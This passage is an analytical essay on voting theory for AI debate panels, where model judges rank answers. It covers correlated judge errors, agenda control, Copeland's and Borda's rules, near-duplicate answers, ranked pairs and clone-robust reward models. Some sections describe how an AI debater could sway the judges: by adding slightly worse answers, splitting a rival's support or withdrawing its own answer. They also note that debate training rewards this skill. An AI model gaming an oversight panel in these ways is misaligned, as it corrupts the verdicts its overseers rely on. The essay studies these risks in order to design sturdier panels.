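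More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors of Jev, the probability model mentioned above, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

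Mixing strong and weak judges makes their votes more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six frontier ones and doubled the panel's effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same benchmark, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

This is why a larger panel may fail to repair a false cycle. Suppose the judges' considered ranking is A, B, C, but most of them overlook the same weakness in C's case against A. Additional judges who also overlook it will mostly vote for C, so the false verdict gets a larger majority and the cycle looks more secure. Judges who reason differently, the opposite speaking order or another debate with new arguments would have a better chance of exposing the mistake. This is an inference from studies of accuracy,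 none of which included an attempt to repair a cycle.

### Showing a third answer

The calculations so far assume that a judge's preference between two answers does not depend on what else is on the list. But consumer researchers have found that adding a product that is clearly worse than one of two existing options can make that option more popular, which they call the attraction effect.

The smaller housing scheme in the city example is an option of this kind. Judges who see it beside the full scheme may think better of the full scheme and prefer it to cutting fares. The person who added the smaller scheme would then have influenced the verdict, though not through agenda control in the strict sense, because the judges' preferences would have changed. A single debate among all the answers leaves judges open to this effect. Separate debates offer some protection, though a judge may remember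 an answer from an earlier debate.

The experiments on model judges described above did not test this, because they did not compare how a judge chooses between two answers with and without a third in view. Researchers could test it by showing one group of judges only fares and housing, showing another group the smaller scheme as well, and comparing how each group ranks fares and housing.

### When the choice of rule matters

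If there is a Condorcet winner and the verdicts are accurate, many voting rules always choose it, and others usually do. Barbaro and Kurella applied Borda's rule, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, and found that 93.4% of its winners were also Condorcet winners. American ranked-choice elections, which repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first preferences, almost always elect the Condorcet winner, according to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023).

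When an election has no Condorcet winner, the choice of voting rule can matter a great deal. Todd and Volić found 16 such elections in their American and Scottish data. Three established rules agreed apart from ties, but the rule Todd and Volić propose agreed with them in only six.

But whether an answer is a Condorcet winner depends on which other answers are on the list. In the city example, leaving out either fares or debt repayment creates a Condorcet winner. The votes then look decisive, and no method of counting them can reveal what was left out. If real cycles are as rare on panels as they are in elections, the person who writes the list will usually have more influence than the person who chooses the voting rule.

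## The uncovered set and Copeland's rule

In the city example, the smaller housing scheme can win because the panel may never compare it with the full one. A panel that has all six results can prevent this by striking out any answer if some other answer beats it and also beats every answer it beats. Miller developed this idea in 1980. It shows how much power an agenda-setter keeps when judges look ahead, and organisers can also use it as a voting rule.

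### Covering

Answer X *covers* answer Y if X beats Y and every answer that Y beats. The *uncovered set* consists of the answers that no other answer covers.

In the example, housing (B) covers the smaller scheme (D), because B beats D 11–0 and also beats debt repayment (C), the only answer D beats. No answer covers any of the other three. Fares (A) beat housing, for instance, but do not cover it, because housing beats debt repayment and fares do not. The uncovered set is therefore A, B and C.

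Equivalently, an answer A is uncovered if, for every other answer B, A beats either B or some answer that beats B. This test is often easier to apply.

| Answer | Beats | Reaches through one other answer | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | C (through B or D) | – |
| B | C, D | A (through C) | – |
| C | A | B, D (through A) | – |
| D | C | A (through C) | B |

The two tests agree because there are no ties. If D cannot reach B, then B beats D, and none of the answers D beats can beat B. B therefore beats D and every answer D beats, which means that B covers D.

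If every judge prefers answer X to answer Y, then X covers Y. Any majority that prefers Y to a third answer Z also prefers X to Z, so X beats everything that Y beats. Covering does not require unanimity, though. B would still cover D if a few judges preferred the smaller scheme.

A Condorcet winner covers every other answer, so it is the only uncovered one. Miller notes that without a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set contains at least three answers that form a cycle. In that case, removing covered answers can shorten the list but cannot reduce it to one.

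All of this assumes an odd number of judges who never call two answers equal. Miller (2006), in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*, lists several definitions of covering that agree under this assumption but can differ when there are ties. A panel that allows ties would have to choose a definition before the debates begin.

### What an agenda-setter can do when judges look ahead

Strategic judges avoid D in the order B, A, C, D, as the first section showed. Miller proved more generally that if a panel uses the amendment procedure and every judge looks ahead, only an uncovered answer can win, whatever the order.

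Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found a quick way to work out the winner. Their method starts by keeping the answer that enters last, then goes backwards through the order, keeping an answer only if it beats every answer kept so far. The final answer kept is the winner. The method drops an answer that loses to one already kept because judges can see that it would not win in the end even if it survived the current round.

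With the order D, B, C, A, we first keep A because it enters last. We then keep C because it beats A. We drop B, which beats C but loses to A, and D, which also loses to A. C is the last answer kept, and the city repays its debt.

This method gives a short proof of Miller's result. The winner beats every other answer that was kept. Each dropped answer lost to a kept answer, which is either the winner or an answer the winner beats. The winner therefore beats every other answer either directly or through one intermediate answer, so it is uncovered.

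Shepsle and Weingast's working paper *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981) concludes that how a body constructs its agenda limits what its majorities can choose. We can therefore predict little about the body's decision if we know only which answers beat which.

In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) described exactly which answers can win. As Miller, Grofman and Feld explain, a chain can start with any answer, and each answer added must beat every answer already in it. The chain is finished when no answer beats all of its members. An answer can win in some order if and only if it is the last one added to a finished chain. To elect it, the agenda-setter puts the chain at the end of the order in reverse, from the last answer added to the first.

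The answers at the top of finished chains make up the *Banks set*. In the example, a chain that starts with A continues to C and stops, because no answer beats both A and C. A chain that starts with C can go to D and then B, and one that starts with B goes to A. No finished chain ends at D, because D beats only C, and B beats both C and D. The Banks set is therefore A, B and C, the same as the uncovered set. On longer lists, the Banks set can be smaller than the uncovered set, so the agenda-setter may be unable to make an uncovered answer win.

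Four answers can be arranged in 24 orders. Working through all of them shows how much difference foresight makes.

| Answer | Orders in which it wins, sincere judges | Orders in which it wins, strategic judges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

If the judges vote strategically, D cannot win, but the agenda-setter can still choose the winner from the other three answers. The result here depends only on which answer comes last. C wins if A is last, B wins if C is last, and A wins if B or D is last.

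The last answer never wins in this example, and *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan, 2021) shows that this is typical. When voters look ahead under the amendment procedure, there is always one answer that can win only if it is the Condorcet winner. Under sincere voting, entering late helps an answer because it has fewer rivals to beat. An official who wants the city to repay its debt should therefore put C last if the judges are sincere, but A last if they are strategic.

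The limit on the agenda-setter matters more when options vary continuously, because McKelvey proved that sincere majority votes can then lead almost anywhere. McKelvey's later *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) showed that strategic voting, competition between two candidates and bargaining in small committees all lead to the uncovered set, which lies around the centre of the voters' preferences.

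### When only some judges look ahead

Miller's result holds only if every judge looks ahead, and Miller doubts that voters can do the calculations when there are many alternatives. It is more likely that only some of the judges on a panel will look ahead, and such a panel can do worse than one in which nobody does.

If the order is B, C, A, D and all eleven judges vote sincerely, B beats C, A beats B, and A beats D, so the city cuts fares. A also wins if all eleven look ahead. The result changes if only the three judges who rank the answers B, D, C, A look ahead. They can see that A, their last choice, will win if they vote sincerely, so they vote for C in the first round. C then beats B 6–5 and A 6–5, but loses to D 8–3. The three judges get their second choice, and the city gets the smaller housing scheme (D), although all eleven judges prefer the full one (B).

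One more strategic judge could prevent this. If any of the three judges who rank C first voted for A in the second round, A would win 6–5 and go on to beat D. But organisers cannot count on the right judge looking ahead, and a panel of AI models with different abilities could easily contain this harmful mixture of judges who look ahead and judges who don't.

Judges may also see what is coming and still refuse to vote strategically. In the 1950s the American congressman Adam Clayton Powell repeatedly proposed denying federal school aid to states with segregated schools. Miller describes three blocs in Congress, none of them a majority:

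- Northern Democrats preferred the bill with Powell's amendment, then the bill without it, then no bill.
- Southern Democrats preferred the bill without the amendment, then no bill, then the bill with it.
- Republicans preferred no bill, then the bill with the amendment, then the bill without it.

The amendment passed, and the amended bill then failed. Northern Democrats could have saved the original bill by voting against the amendment, but that would have meant publicly opposing a measure their constituents supported. These rankings are a simplification, and some Republicans may have backed the amendment solely to defeat the bill. In an AI debate, the instructions would put similar pressure on judges to vote sincerely.

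### Other kinds of agenda

Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, object that such results assume the amendment procedure, while real committees and legislatures, including Congress, often use other procedures. Under a different procedure, a covered answer can win even when every judge anticipates later votes.

Suppose the panel uses the successive procedure, accepting or rejecting one answer at a time, in the order D, C, A, B. If the judges reject both D and C, they will choose A over B. So if they reject D, they will accept C, because C beats A 6–5. The first vote is therefore a choice between D and C, which D wins 8–3. The city builds D, even though every judge looked ahead correctly and all eleven prefer B to D.

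This example follows from a general result that Miller reports. Strategic voting under the successive procedure produces the same winner as sincere voting under the amendment procedure with the order reversed. Every answer in the top cycle, including D, can therefore win.

A better agenda can prevent D from winning without any foresight. Horan describes a rule in the Swiss parliament under which members vote first on the proposals that differ least. In the city example, B and D would meet in the first round, and D would lose 11–0. Somebody would still have to decide which answers were most alike, and the order of the remaining comparisons would affect the result. Horan also points out that no agenda with more than two answers can treat them all equally.

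### Committees in the laboratory

These theorems don't establish how often real groups choose uncovered answers. *The uncovered set and its applications*, by Bianco, Kam and colleagues, reports 103 experimental sessions in which people voted on a point in a two-dimensional space, somewhat like choosing a location on a map. Each participant had an ideal point and earned less money the further the group's choice was from it.

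Voting began from a point that was worse for everyone than some alternative. The experimenters picked a participant at random to propose a new point, and the group accepted or rejected it by majority vote. The group then voted on whether to stop or hear another proposal. Groups of five could exchange anonymous messages by computer, while groups of 35 used paper and communicated little or not at all. The experimenters tested two arrangements of ideal points for each group size.

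| Group | Sessions | Final choice in the uncovered set | In the set or just outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, first arrangement | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| 5 people, second arrangement | 28 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

Altogether, 65 of the 103 final choices (63%) were in the uncovered set, and 78 (76%) were in it or just outside it.

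The second row is more informative than the perfect score in the first. In the first arrangement, the uncovered set took up about 64% of the Pareto set, the area in which no alternative would be better for everyone. In the second, it took up only 18% but attracted 61% of the choices. Groups were clearly drawn towards the uncovered set, but 39% of their choices fell outside it.

Earlier experiments fit this pattern. In the late 1970s, Fiorina and Plott ran three series of committee experiments and rejected 12 of the 16 theories they tested. In the third series, none of the 16 predicted the results well. Bianco and colleagues later reanalysed that series and found that 12 of the 15 final choices were in the uncovered set.

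They also tested a rival theory, which predicts that choices will cluster around the "strong point", the point that loses to the fewest others. It is the closest equivalent of a Copeland winner when options vary continuously. If the theory were right, choices should have been spread evenly around that point. Instead, more of them fell on the sides where more of the uncovered set lay.

The experiments give evidence that people discussing and bargaining under majority rule tend to avoid covered options. A panel of judges who only listen to debates and vote may not have the same tendency. The experiments also don't directly test Miller's limit on agenda control, because nobody fixed the agenda in advance and participants could keep making new proposals.

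### Striking out covered answers

Organisers can rule out covered answers without relying on foresight by running a round robin or collecting full rankings, then removing every answer that is covered. The order of comparison no longer matters, and judges need only report their true preferences. Some judges may still gain by misreporting them, a risk that Miller says exists under every rule for choosing among three or more candidates.

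The main practical weakness is sensitivity to error. Suppose the panel holds a separate debate on each pair and mistakenly prefers C to B. D still beats C, and C now appears to beat B, so D can reach every other answer and returns to the uncovered set, even if all eleven judges still say they prefer B to D. Asking each judge for a full ranking would prevent this, because no judge's ranking can contain a cycle.

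The uncovered set may not eliminate any answers from a very long list. Fey's *Choosing from a Large Tournament* shows that if a coin toss decides each comparison, the chance that the uncovered set contains every answer approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The same is true of the Banks set, so even an agenda-setter facing strategic judges could then elect any answer on the list.

This is less of a problem for lists short enough for judges to debate. X covers Y if X beats Y and no third answer loses to Y but beats X. Under Fey's assumption, each third answer has a 3/4 chance of not doing both, so a list of *k* answers contains an average of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 × (3/4)^(*k* − 2) cases of one answer covering another. That is 4.5 cases with ten answers and 0.14 with thirty. Real preferences are also more orderly than coin tosses, and Fey notes that the uncovered set is much more selective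 when voters prefer options close to their own position.

Questions about who gets what are harder. Suppose three judges represent three neighbourhoods, and each wants as much as possible of a ten-million budget.

| Division | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 | Neighbourhood 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Q beats P with the votes of neighbourhoods 1 and 2, but it does not cover P, because P beats R and R beats Q. Miller, who provides these figures, shows that whenever one division beats another, there is generally a third that beats the first and loses to the second. The uncovered set therefore rules out very few candidate answers if every division is a candidate.

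### Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule chooses the answer that beats the most others. This answer is always in the uncovered set. If Y covers X, then Y beats X and everything X beats, so Y has at least one more win than X. X therefore cannot have the most wins.

Without D, answers A, B and C tie with one win each. When D is added, A and B have two wins each, while C and D have one. Adding D, the smaller housing scheme, therefore removes C, debt repayment, from the tie, although D cannot win and no judge has changed their mind about the other three answers.

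D has this effect because it is a near-duplicate of B, so every other candidate gets the same result against D as against B. A therefore gains a win and C gains a loss. B also gains a win, because everyone prefers it to D.

Ties are common under Copeland's rule, and with three or four answers and no Condorcet winner, a tie for first place is unavoidable. Three answers in a cycle have one win each. Four answers have six wins among them, and without a Condorcet winner none can have more than two. If only one answer had two wins, the total could be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so at least two answers must tie for first place. With three or four answers, Copeland's rule therefore picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner.

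With five answers, Copeland's rule can pick a single winner when there is no Condorcet winner, but it usually does not. Of the 1,024 possible sets of results, 704 contain no Condorcet winner, and only 280 of those (40%) give one answer more wins than any other. Fey shows that when the list of answers is long, the winner's lead over the runner-up is almost always small compared with the number of answers, and warns against treating the winner as much better. If the lead is only one win, a single mistaken verdict could remove it.

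### How a tie-break brings back agenda control

An obvious way to break a tie between two answers is to choose whichever beats the other. With D on the list, A then wins, because it beats B 8–3. But someone who knows the tie-break can choose the winner by adding a worse version of an existing answer. In the table below, every judge ranks the new answer just below the original.

| Answer added to A, B and C | Wins | Tied for first | Winner of the tie-break |
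|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 1, B 1, C 1 | A, B and C | None, because they form a cycle |
| A smaller fare cut | A 2, B 1, C 2, new answer 1 | A and C | C |
| A smaller housing scheme (D) | A 2, B 2, C 1, new answer 1 | A and B | A |
| A smaller debt repayment | A 1, B 2, C 2, new answer 1 | B and C | B |

The person writing the list can get an answer elected by adding a worse version of the answer it beats. For example, an official who wants to cut fares would add a smaller housing scheme to the list. The tactic is hard to spot because the addition seems meant to help people who favour housing.

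Two additions can make the tie-break unnecessary. If the list contains both a smaller housing scheme and a smaller debt repayment, B has three wins, against C and both new answers, and no other answer has more than two. The official has then elected B outright, again without changing anyone's view of the original three answers.

Removing covered answers before counting the wins stops all of these tactics. With an odd number of judges and no ties, one of any two near-duplicates covers the other, because they have the same results against everything else. In each row of the table, this removes the new answer and leaves A, B and C in a three-way tie, which the panel still has to break.

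That choice can restore the power that the rule removed. If the panel picks whichever tied answer appears first on the list, the person who orders the list decides. A chair with a casting vote has the same power over any cycle of three answers. Organisers could instead choose the answer with the narrowest worst defeat, which would select A, fares, because its only defeat is 6–5. That tie-break uses the size of each majority, which Copeland's rule ignores. It also works only if organisers have first removed covered answers. Otherwise, adding a smaller debt repayment to the list takes A out of the tie and leaves B and C, each with a worst defeat of 8–3.

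Some ways of manipulating Copeland's rule are NP-hard, such as working out which answers to add so that a particular answer wins. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty offers little protection when the list is short. Ten possible additions give only 1,024 combinations, and an ordinary computer could count the wins for all of them in under a second. Predicting how the judges will vote on each pair is harder, but training a debater to win debates also rewards it for getting better at this.

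## Borda, other positional rules and near-duplicate answers

Copeland's rule gives an answer the same credit for winning 6–5 as for winning 11–0, and it often produces ties. Positional rules use more of what the judges report. Each judge ranks all the answers, each place in the ranking earns a fixed number of points, and the answer with the most points wins. The judges rank everything at once, so nobody can influence the result through the order of comparison. But under some positional rules, whoever selects the answers can change the winner by adding one that no judge would rank first.

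### Points for each place

Positional rules differ only in how many points each place earns. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. Borda's rule gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it, so with four answers the places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The veto rule gives one point for every place except the last. The table shows the results of these rules for the eleven judges' rankings, with and without the smaller housing scheme (D).

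| Rule | Totals without D | Totals with D |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 5, B 3, C 3 | A 5, B 3, C 3, D 0 |
| Borda | A 13, B 11, C 9 | B 22, A 21, C 12, D 11 |
| Veto | A 8, B 8, C 6 | B 11, A 8, D 8, C 6 |

Under Borda's rule, adding D changes the winner from fares (A) to the full housing scheme (B). Under the veto rule, adding D breaks a tie between A and B in favour of B. Yet every judge ranks D below B, and no judge has changed their mind about the other three answers.

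D has no effect under plurality because no judge ranks it first, but plurality also ignores everything below first place. Suppose nine judges all rank the same answer second, and their first choices divide equally among three others. That answer beats each of the others 6–3 but gets no points under plurality. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, uses a similar example and proves that Borda's is the only positional rule that never makes the mistake of choosing an answer when another answer beats it and also gets more votes than it does against each of the remaining answers.

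An answer's Borda total is also the number of votes it wins across all its pairwise comparisons. A's 21 points are its 8 votes against B, 5 against C and 8 against D. Organisers can therefore apply Borda's rule to a round robin of two-sided debates, whereas plurality requires each judge to name a first choice. A judge's mistake in one debate moves a single point from one answer to another under Borda's rule, but it can turn a win into a loss under Copeland's rule.

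### How a worse answer helps the original

D helps B because B gets all 11 votes against D, while A gets only 8. B gains three more points than A, so A's two-point lead becomes a one-point deficit.

The standard objection to Borda's rule, according to Dummett (1998) in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, is that someone who favours an option can help it by adding another that every voter ranks immediately below it. Dummett thought this tactic "not greatly to be feared", but took it as a sign of a real defect. Borda's rule treats every step down a ranking as equally large, even when one step is tiny and another is not. An option with no similar option below it is therefore at a disadvantage.

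Dummett proposes varying the size of the steps according to how dissimilar the voters find the options, as judged from their rankings. He describes two ways of doing so, which often but not always reverse the effect of the added option, and questions whether removing the effect altogether would be desirable.

Nehring shows that adding enough slightly inferior versions of an option can overturn any majority against it, as long as somebody prefers it. Suppose the list has only A and B, and A wins 8–3. Somebody adds *n* worse versions of B, which every judge ranks directly below B. Each of the three judges who prefer B now gives it *n* + 1 more points than A, while each of the other eight gives A one more point than B. B wins if 3(*n* + 1) is greater than 8, so two extra versions are enough. If only one of the eleven judges preferred B, B would need ten.

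Dummett's reassurance is harder to accept when models write the answers. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Cloning in Elections*, concede that a suitably similar candidate may be hard to recruit for a political election, but point out that software agents voting on a joint plan can easily produce minor variations of it. They also note that a manipulator can predict the results of adding a variation better than those of adding an entirely new candidate, because the manipulator already knows roughly where voters will rank the variation.

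### Arrow's theorem and the case for Borda's rule

Borda's rule breaks a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in the early 1950s, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under this condition, how a group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy this condition and also meet three others:

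- It produces a group ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda's rule always produces a ranking, sometimes with ties, but violates independence.

Arrow's theorem implies that, under any reasonable way of ranking three or more answers in an AI debate, the order of two answers must sometimes depend on the judges' opinions of a third. A debater may then be able to help an answer without persuading any judge that it is better than its rival. The theorem assumes a fixed list of answers, but we can treat a withdrawn answer as one that every judge ranks last. It does not show how often such opportunities arise or whether a debater could find them.

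Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict. Its main purpose is to prevent vote-splitting, but it also excludes evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 55% of voters rank three options Y, X, Z. If the other 45% rank them X, Z, Y, Borda's rule puts X first. If they rank them X, Y, Z instead, it puts Y first, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Maskin defends this result because voters who place Z between X and Y probably see a larger gap between the two than voters who rank X and Y next to each other.

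Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The group's ranking of X and Y must stay the same if every voter ranks them in the same order as before and places the same number of options between them. This is still strong enough to rule out plurality and the kind of vote-splitting that it allows. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only method that satisfies the weaker condition together with the following requirements:

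- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It treats all voters equally and all options equally.
- Moving an option up in someone's ranking never harms it, and breaks any tie in its favour.
- If separate groups of voters all arrive at the same ranking, its top option also comes first when the groups combine.
- A small enough change in the shares of voters holding each ranking does not reverse a strict preference.

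The weaker condition allows D to change the result in the city example. Three judges rank the answers B, D, C, A, which puts D between housing and fares. Under Borda's rule, this counts as evidence that they prefer housing to fares more strongly than their rankings without D suggested, and it accounts for the whole three-point change.

Maskin's inference about strength of preference assumes that, before seeing the rankings, an observer has no reason to treat one option differently from another. That assumption fails if someone wrote D to be a slightly worse version of B. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that the three judges would put D just below B, so D's position adds almost no information about housing and fares. Nehring similarly argues that an extra comparison may carry some information when the options are merely labels, but that an obviously minor variation gives no reason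 to change the result. Borda's rule treats both cases the same way, so the case for using it is strongest when nobody with a stake in the verdict wrote the list.

### Independence of near-duplicates

D is a near-duplicate of B, since no judge ranks another answer between them. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding or removing a near-duplicate should make no substantial difference to an election. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, state the condition in two parts. When one of a group of near-duplicates leaves the list:

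1. some member of the group still wins if, and only if, some member won before;
2. any answer outside the group still wins if, and only if, it won before.

They present this as a weaker version of an ideal in which removing a losing option would never change the result. No practical voting rule can meet that ideal, because cycles can occur.

Borda's rule fails the condition because D helps B. Under plurality, a near-duplicate can hurt the original by splitting its supporters. Elkind and colleagues recount that Tideman used vote splitting to win an election at age 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

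Similar candidates can also split the vote without anyone planning it. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, a Republican who had narrowly lost the party's primary ran as an independent. The two Republicans received 182,442 votes between them, but the Democrat won with 116,677. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce the problem of similar candidates.

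Whether a near-duplicate helps or hurts depends on how many points the rule gives each place. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, consumers vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony, so everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If Sony enters a second, similar model, the 60 per cent vote for the two Sonys instead, and one of them wins.

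### Ranked pairs

Tideman also devised a rule, *ranked pairs*, that avoids these effects. It starts with the most decisive majorities and works down, keeping each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In the city example:

1. B's 11–0 majority over D comes first, and the rule keeps it.
2. Next come four majorities of 8–3: A over B, B over C, A over D, and D over C. The rule keeps all four, which gives the ranking A, B, D, C.
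3. C's 6–5 majority over A would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it.

A wins. Without D, the rule keeps A over B and B over C and again skips C over A, so A still wins. D cannot help B here because B's margin over D does not affect B's result against A. Under Copeland's rule, by contrast, adding D removes C from a tie for first place.

Ranked pairs can keep all four 8–3 majorities in the example, but sometimes equal majorities form a cycle and the rule must leave one out. Zavist and Tideman found an election with seven candidates and nine voters in which one candidate can win only if a near-duplicate of another candidate is on the ballot. They proved that ranked pairs becomes fully independent of near-duplicates if one voter's ranking breaks all ties between equal majorities.

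Small panels will need a tie-break more often than large electorates. Ten answers require 45 pairwise comparisons, but eleven judges can produce only six sizes of majority, from 6–5 to 11–0, so some majorities must be the same size. The tie-breaking judge has more influence than the others, so organisers would need to choose that judge before anyone knows the votes.

### Which near-duplicate wins

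Tideman's condition does not require a rule to choose the better of two near-duplicates. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with instant-runoff voting, the method used in American ranked-choice elections. When an option is eliminated, each of its votes passes to that voter's next choice. In their example, twelve voters rank four options, two of which, P and Q, are near-duplicates.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
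|---|---|
| 3 | P, Q, R, S |
| 2 | Q, P, R, S |
| 4 | R, S, Q, P |
| 3 | S, Q, P, R |

Q has only two first-place votes, so it is eliminated first, and its votes pass to P. S is eliminated next, and P beats R 8–4. Instant-runoff voting meets Tideman's condition, but here it chooses P even though nine of the twelve voters prefer Q to P.

*Composition consistency* is a stricter condition that rules this out. A rule meets it if applying the rule to the full list always gives the same result as applying it in two stages, first to choose among groups of near-duplicates, with each group treated as one option, and then to choose within the winning group. Berker and colleagues prove that any rule meeting this condition also meets Tideman's. They prove that instant-runoff voting fails composition consistency, while ranked pairs meets it if a fixed voter breaks ties.

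A composition-consistent rule would let organisers hold fewer debates. They could first debate fares, housing and debt, and debate the size of the housing scheme only if housing won. In the city example, this would take at most four debates instead of six. But the organisers would have to guess in advance which answers the judges would treat as near-duplicates.

Berker and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any rule composition-consistent, provided the rule treats all options alike. The procedure finds the near-duplicates in the judges' rankings, groups them, and applies the original rule first to the groups and then within the winning group. In the city example, it groups B with D, and A wins under Borda's rule with 13 points, as it did without D.

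A change in one judge's ranking can undo this repair. If one of the five judges who rank the answers A, B, D, C swaps the last two, C stands between B and D in that judge's ranking. B and D are then no longer near-duplicates, so the procedure does not group them, and Borda's rule again gives B 22 points and A 21. Ranked pairs still chooses A, because the swap only reduces D's majority over C from 8–3 to 7–4.

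### Splitting support without a near-duplicate

Because a single judge can break up a pair of near-duplicates, a debater can divide a rival's supporters without writing a near-duplicate of the rival's answer, as long as its own answer appeals to many of them. For example, a debater who wanted to weaken the case for cutting fares might propose free travel for schoolchildren. Some of the judges who favour cheaper transport would rank it first, while others might rank it below housing or debt.

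*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) gives a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant-runoff voting. Of every 100 voters, 37 ranked the Republican first, then the Democrat, then the Progressive. Another 29 ranked the Democrat first, then the Progressive, then the Republican, and 34 ranked the Progressive first, then the Democrat, then the Republican. The Democrat would have beaten the Progressive 66–34 and the Republican 63–37, but had the fewest first places and was eliminated in the first round, so the Progressive won. The Democrat would have won if the Republican had not run, even though the Republican was not a near-duplicate of either other candidate.

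Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, Split Cycle, prevents this. It discards the narrowest majority in each cycle, all at once, then chooses the answers that no remaining majority defeats. In the city example, C's 6–5 win over A is the narrowest in every cycle, so the rule discards it and chooses A.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle is independent of near-duplicates and has a property they call stability for winners. If an answer wins, and a majority prefers it to a new answer, it still wins after the new answer is added to the list. Ranked pairs sometimes violates this condition.

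A drawback of Split Cycle is that it produces more ties. Every winner under ranked pairs also wins under Split Cycle, but Split Cycle may choose other candidates as well. Holliday and Pacuit looked at simulated elections with six or seven candidates and 55 or 101 voters in which Split Cycle had more winners than ranked pairs. When all rankings were equally likely, ranked pairs violated stability for winners in about 85% of these elections. They conclude that much of the extra decisiveness of ranked pairs comes from wrongly excluding a candidate.

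Stability for winners still leaves the person who writes the list with considerable power. Suppose the city considers only fares and debt repayment, and debt wins 6–5. An official who favours fares then adds the smaller housing scheme (D). Fares beat D 8–3 and D beats debt 8–3, so both ranked pairs and Split Cycle discard the narrow win for debt and choose fares. D is not a near-duplicate of either original option, and stability for winners does not protect debt because a majority prefers D to debt.

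Holliday and Pacuit consider this kind of change legitimate. They think it is fairest to resolve a cycle of majorities by disregarding the narrowest one, and the panel can discover the cycle only if the extra answer is on the list. This is a reasonable view of how to choose among three given answers, but it does not help a city decide whether the official should have been free to add the third.

### Near-duplicates in preference training

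Developers may use something close to Borda's rule without meaning to. To train a model on human preferences, they usually collect choices between pairs of answers and fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer to help predict those choices. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method ranks answers by their average share of votes against all the others, much as Borda's rule does. They prove that adding a nearly identical answer can substantially change the scores, even with enough data to measure every pairwise preference accurately.

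Their solution gives less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers, and weight it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other listed answer. Adding a near-copy mostly splits the original's share between the two and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. They prove that the resulting scores then change very little, provided people value similar answers similarly.

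Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of people, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same. They present this as an illustration and say it does not show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

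The weighted method protects better against copies than against deliberately worse versions, so it would not necessarily stop D from helping B. Its guarantee covers answers so similar that people would divide almost evenly between them, but all eleven judges prefer B to D. Suppose B and D each count as half an answer, and we add up each answer's majority margins (votes for minus votes against). A scores 4 and B scores 5.5, so B (housing) still wins.

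Nehring suggests giving no weight to comparisons with any answer that every judge ranks below the same alternative. That removes D's influence, and A wins by 4 to 0. One version of this idea weights each comparison by how many judges rank the opposing answer first, and it also chooses A. But it sometimes rejects a Condorcet winner, and moving an answer up in some judges' rankings can make that answer lose.

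### When a debater withdraws an answer

Debaters may also influence the verdict by withdrawing their own answers. Suppose the list contains fares, housing and debt, and ranked pairs chooses fares. If the debater for housing prefers repaying the city's debt to cutting fares, it can withdraw its answer. The panel then compares only fares and debt, and debt wins 6–5.

Changing the rule does not solve this problem if a majority vote decides between the last two answers. Since A, B and C form a cycle, whichever answer wins would lose a head-to-head vote against one of the others. If A wins, withdrawing B elects C. If B wins, withdrawing C elects A, and if C wins, withdrawing A elects B.

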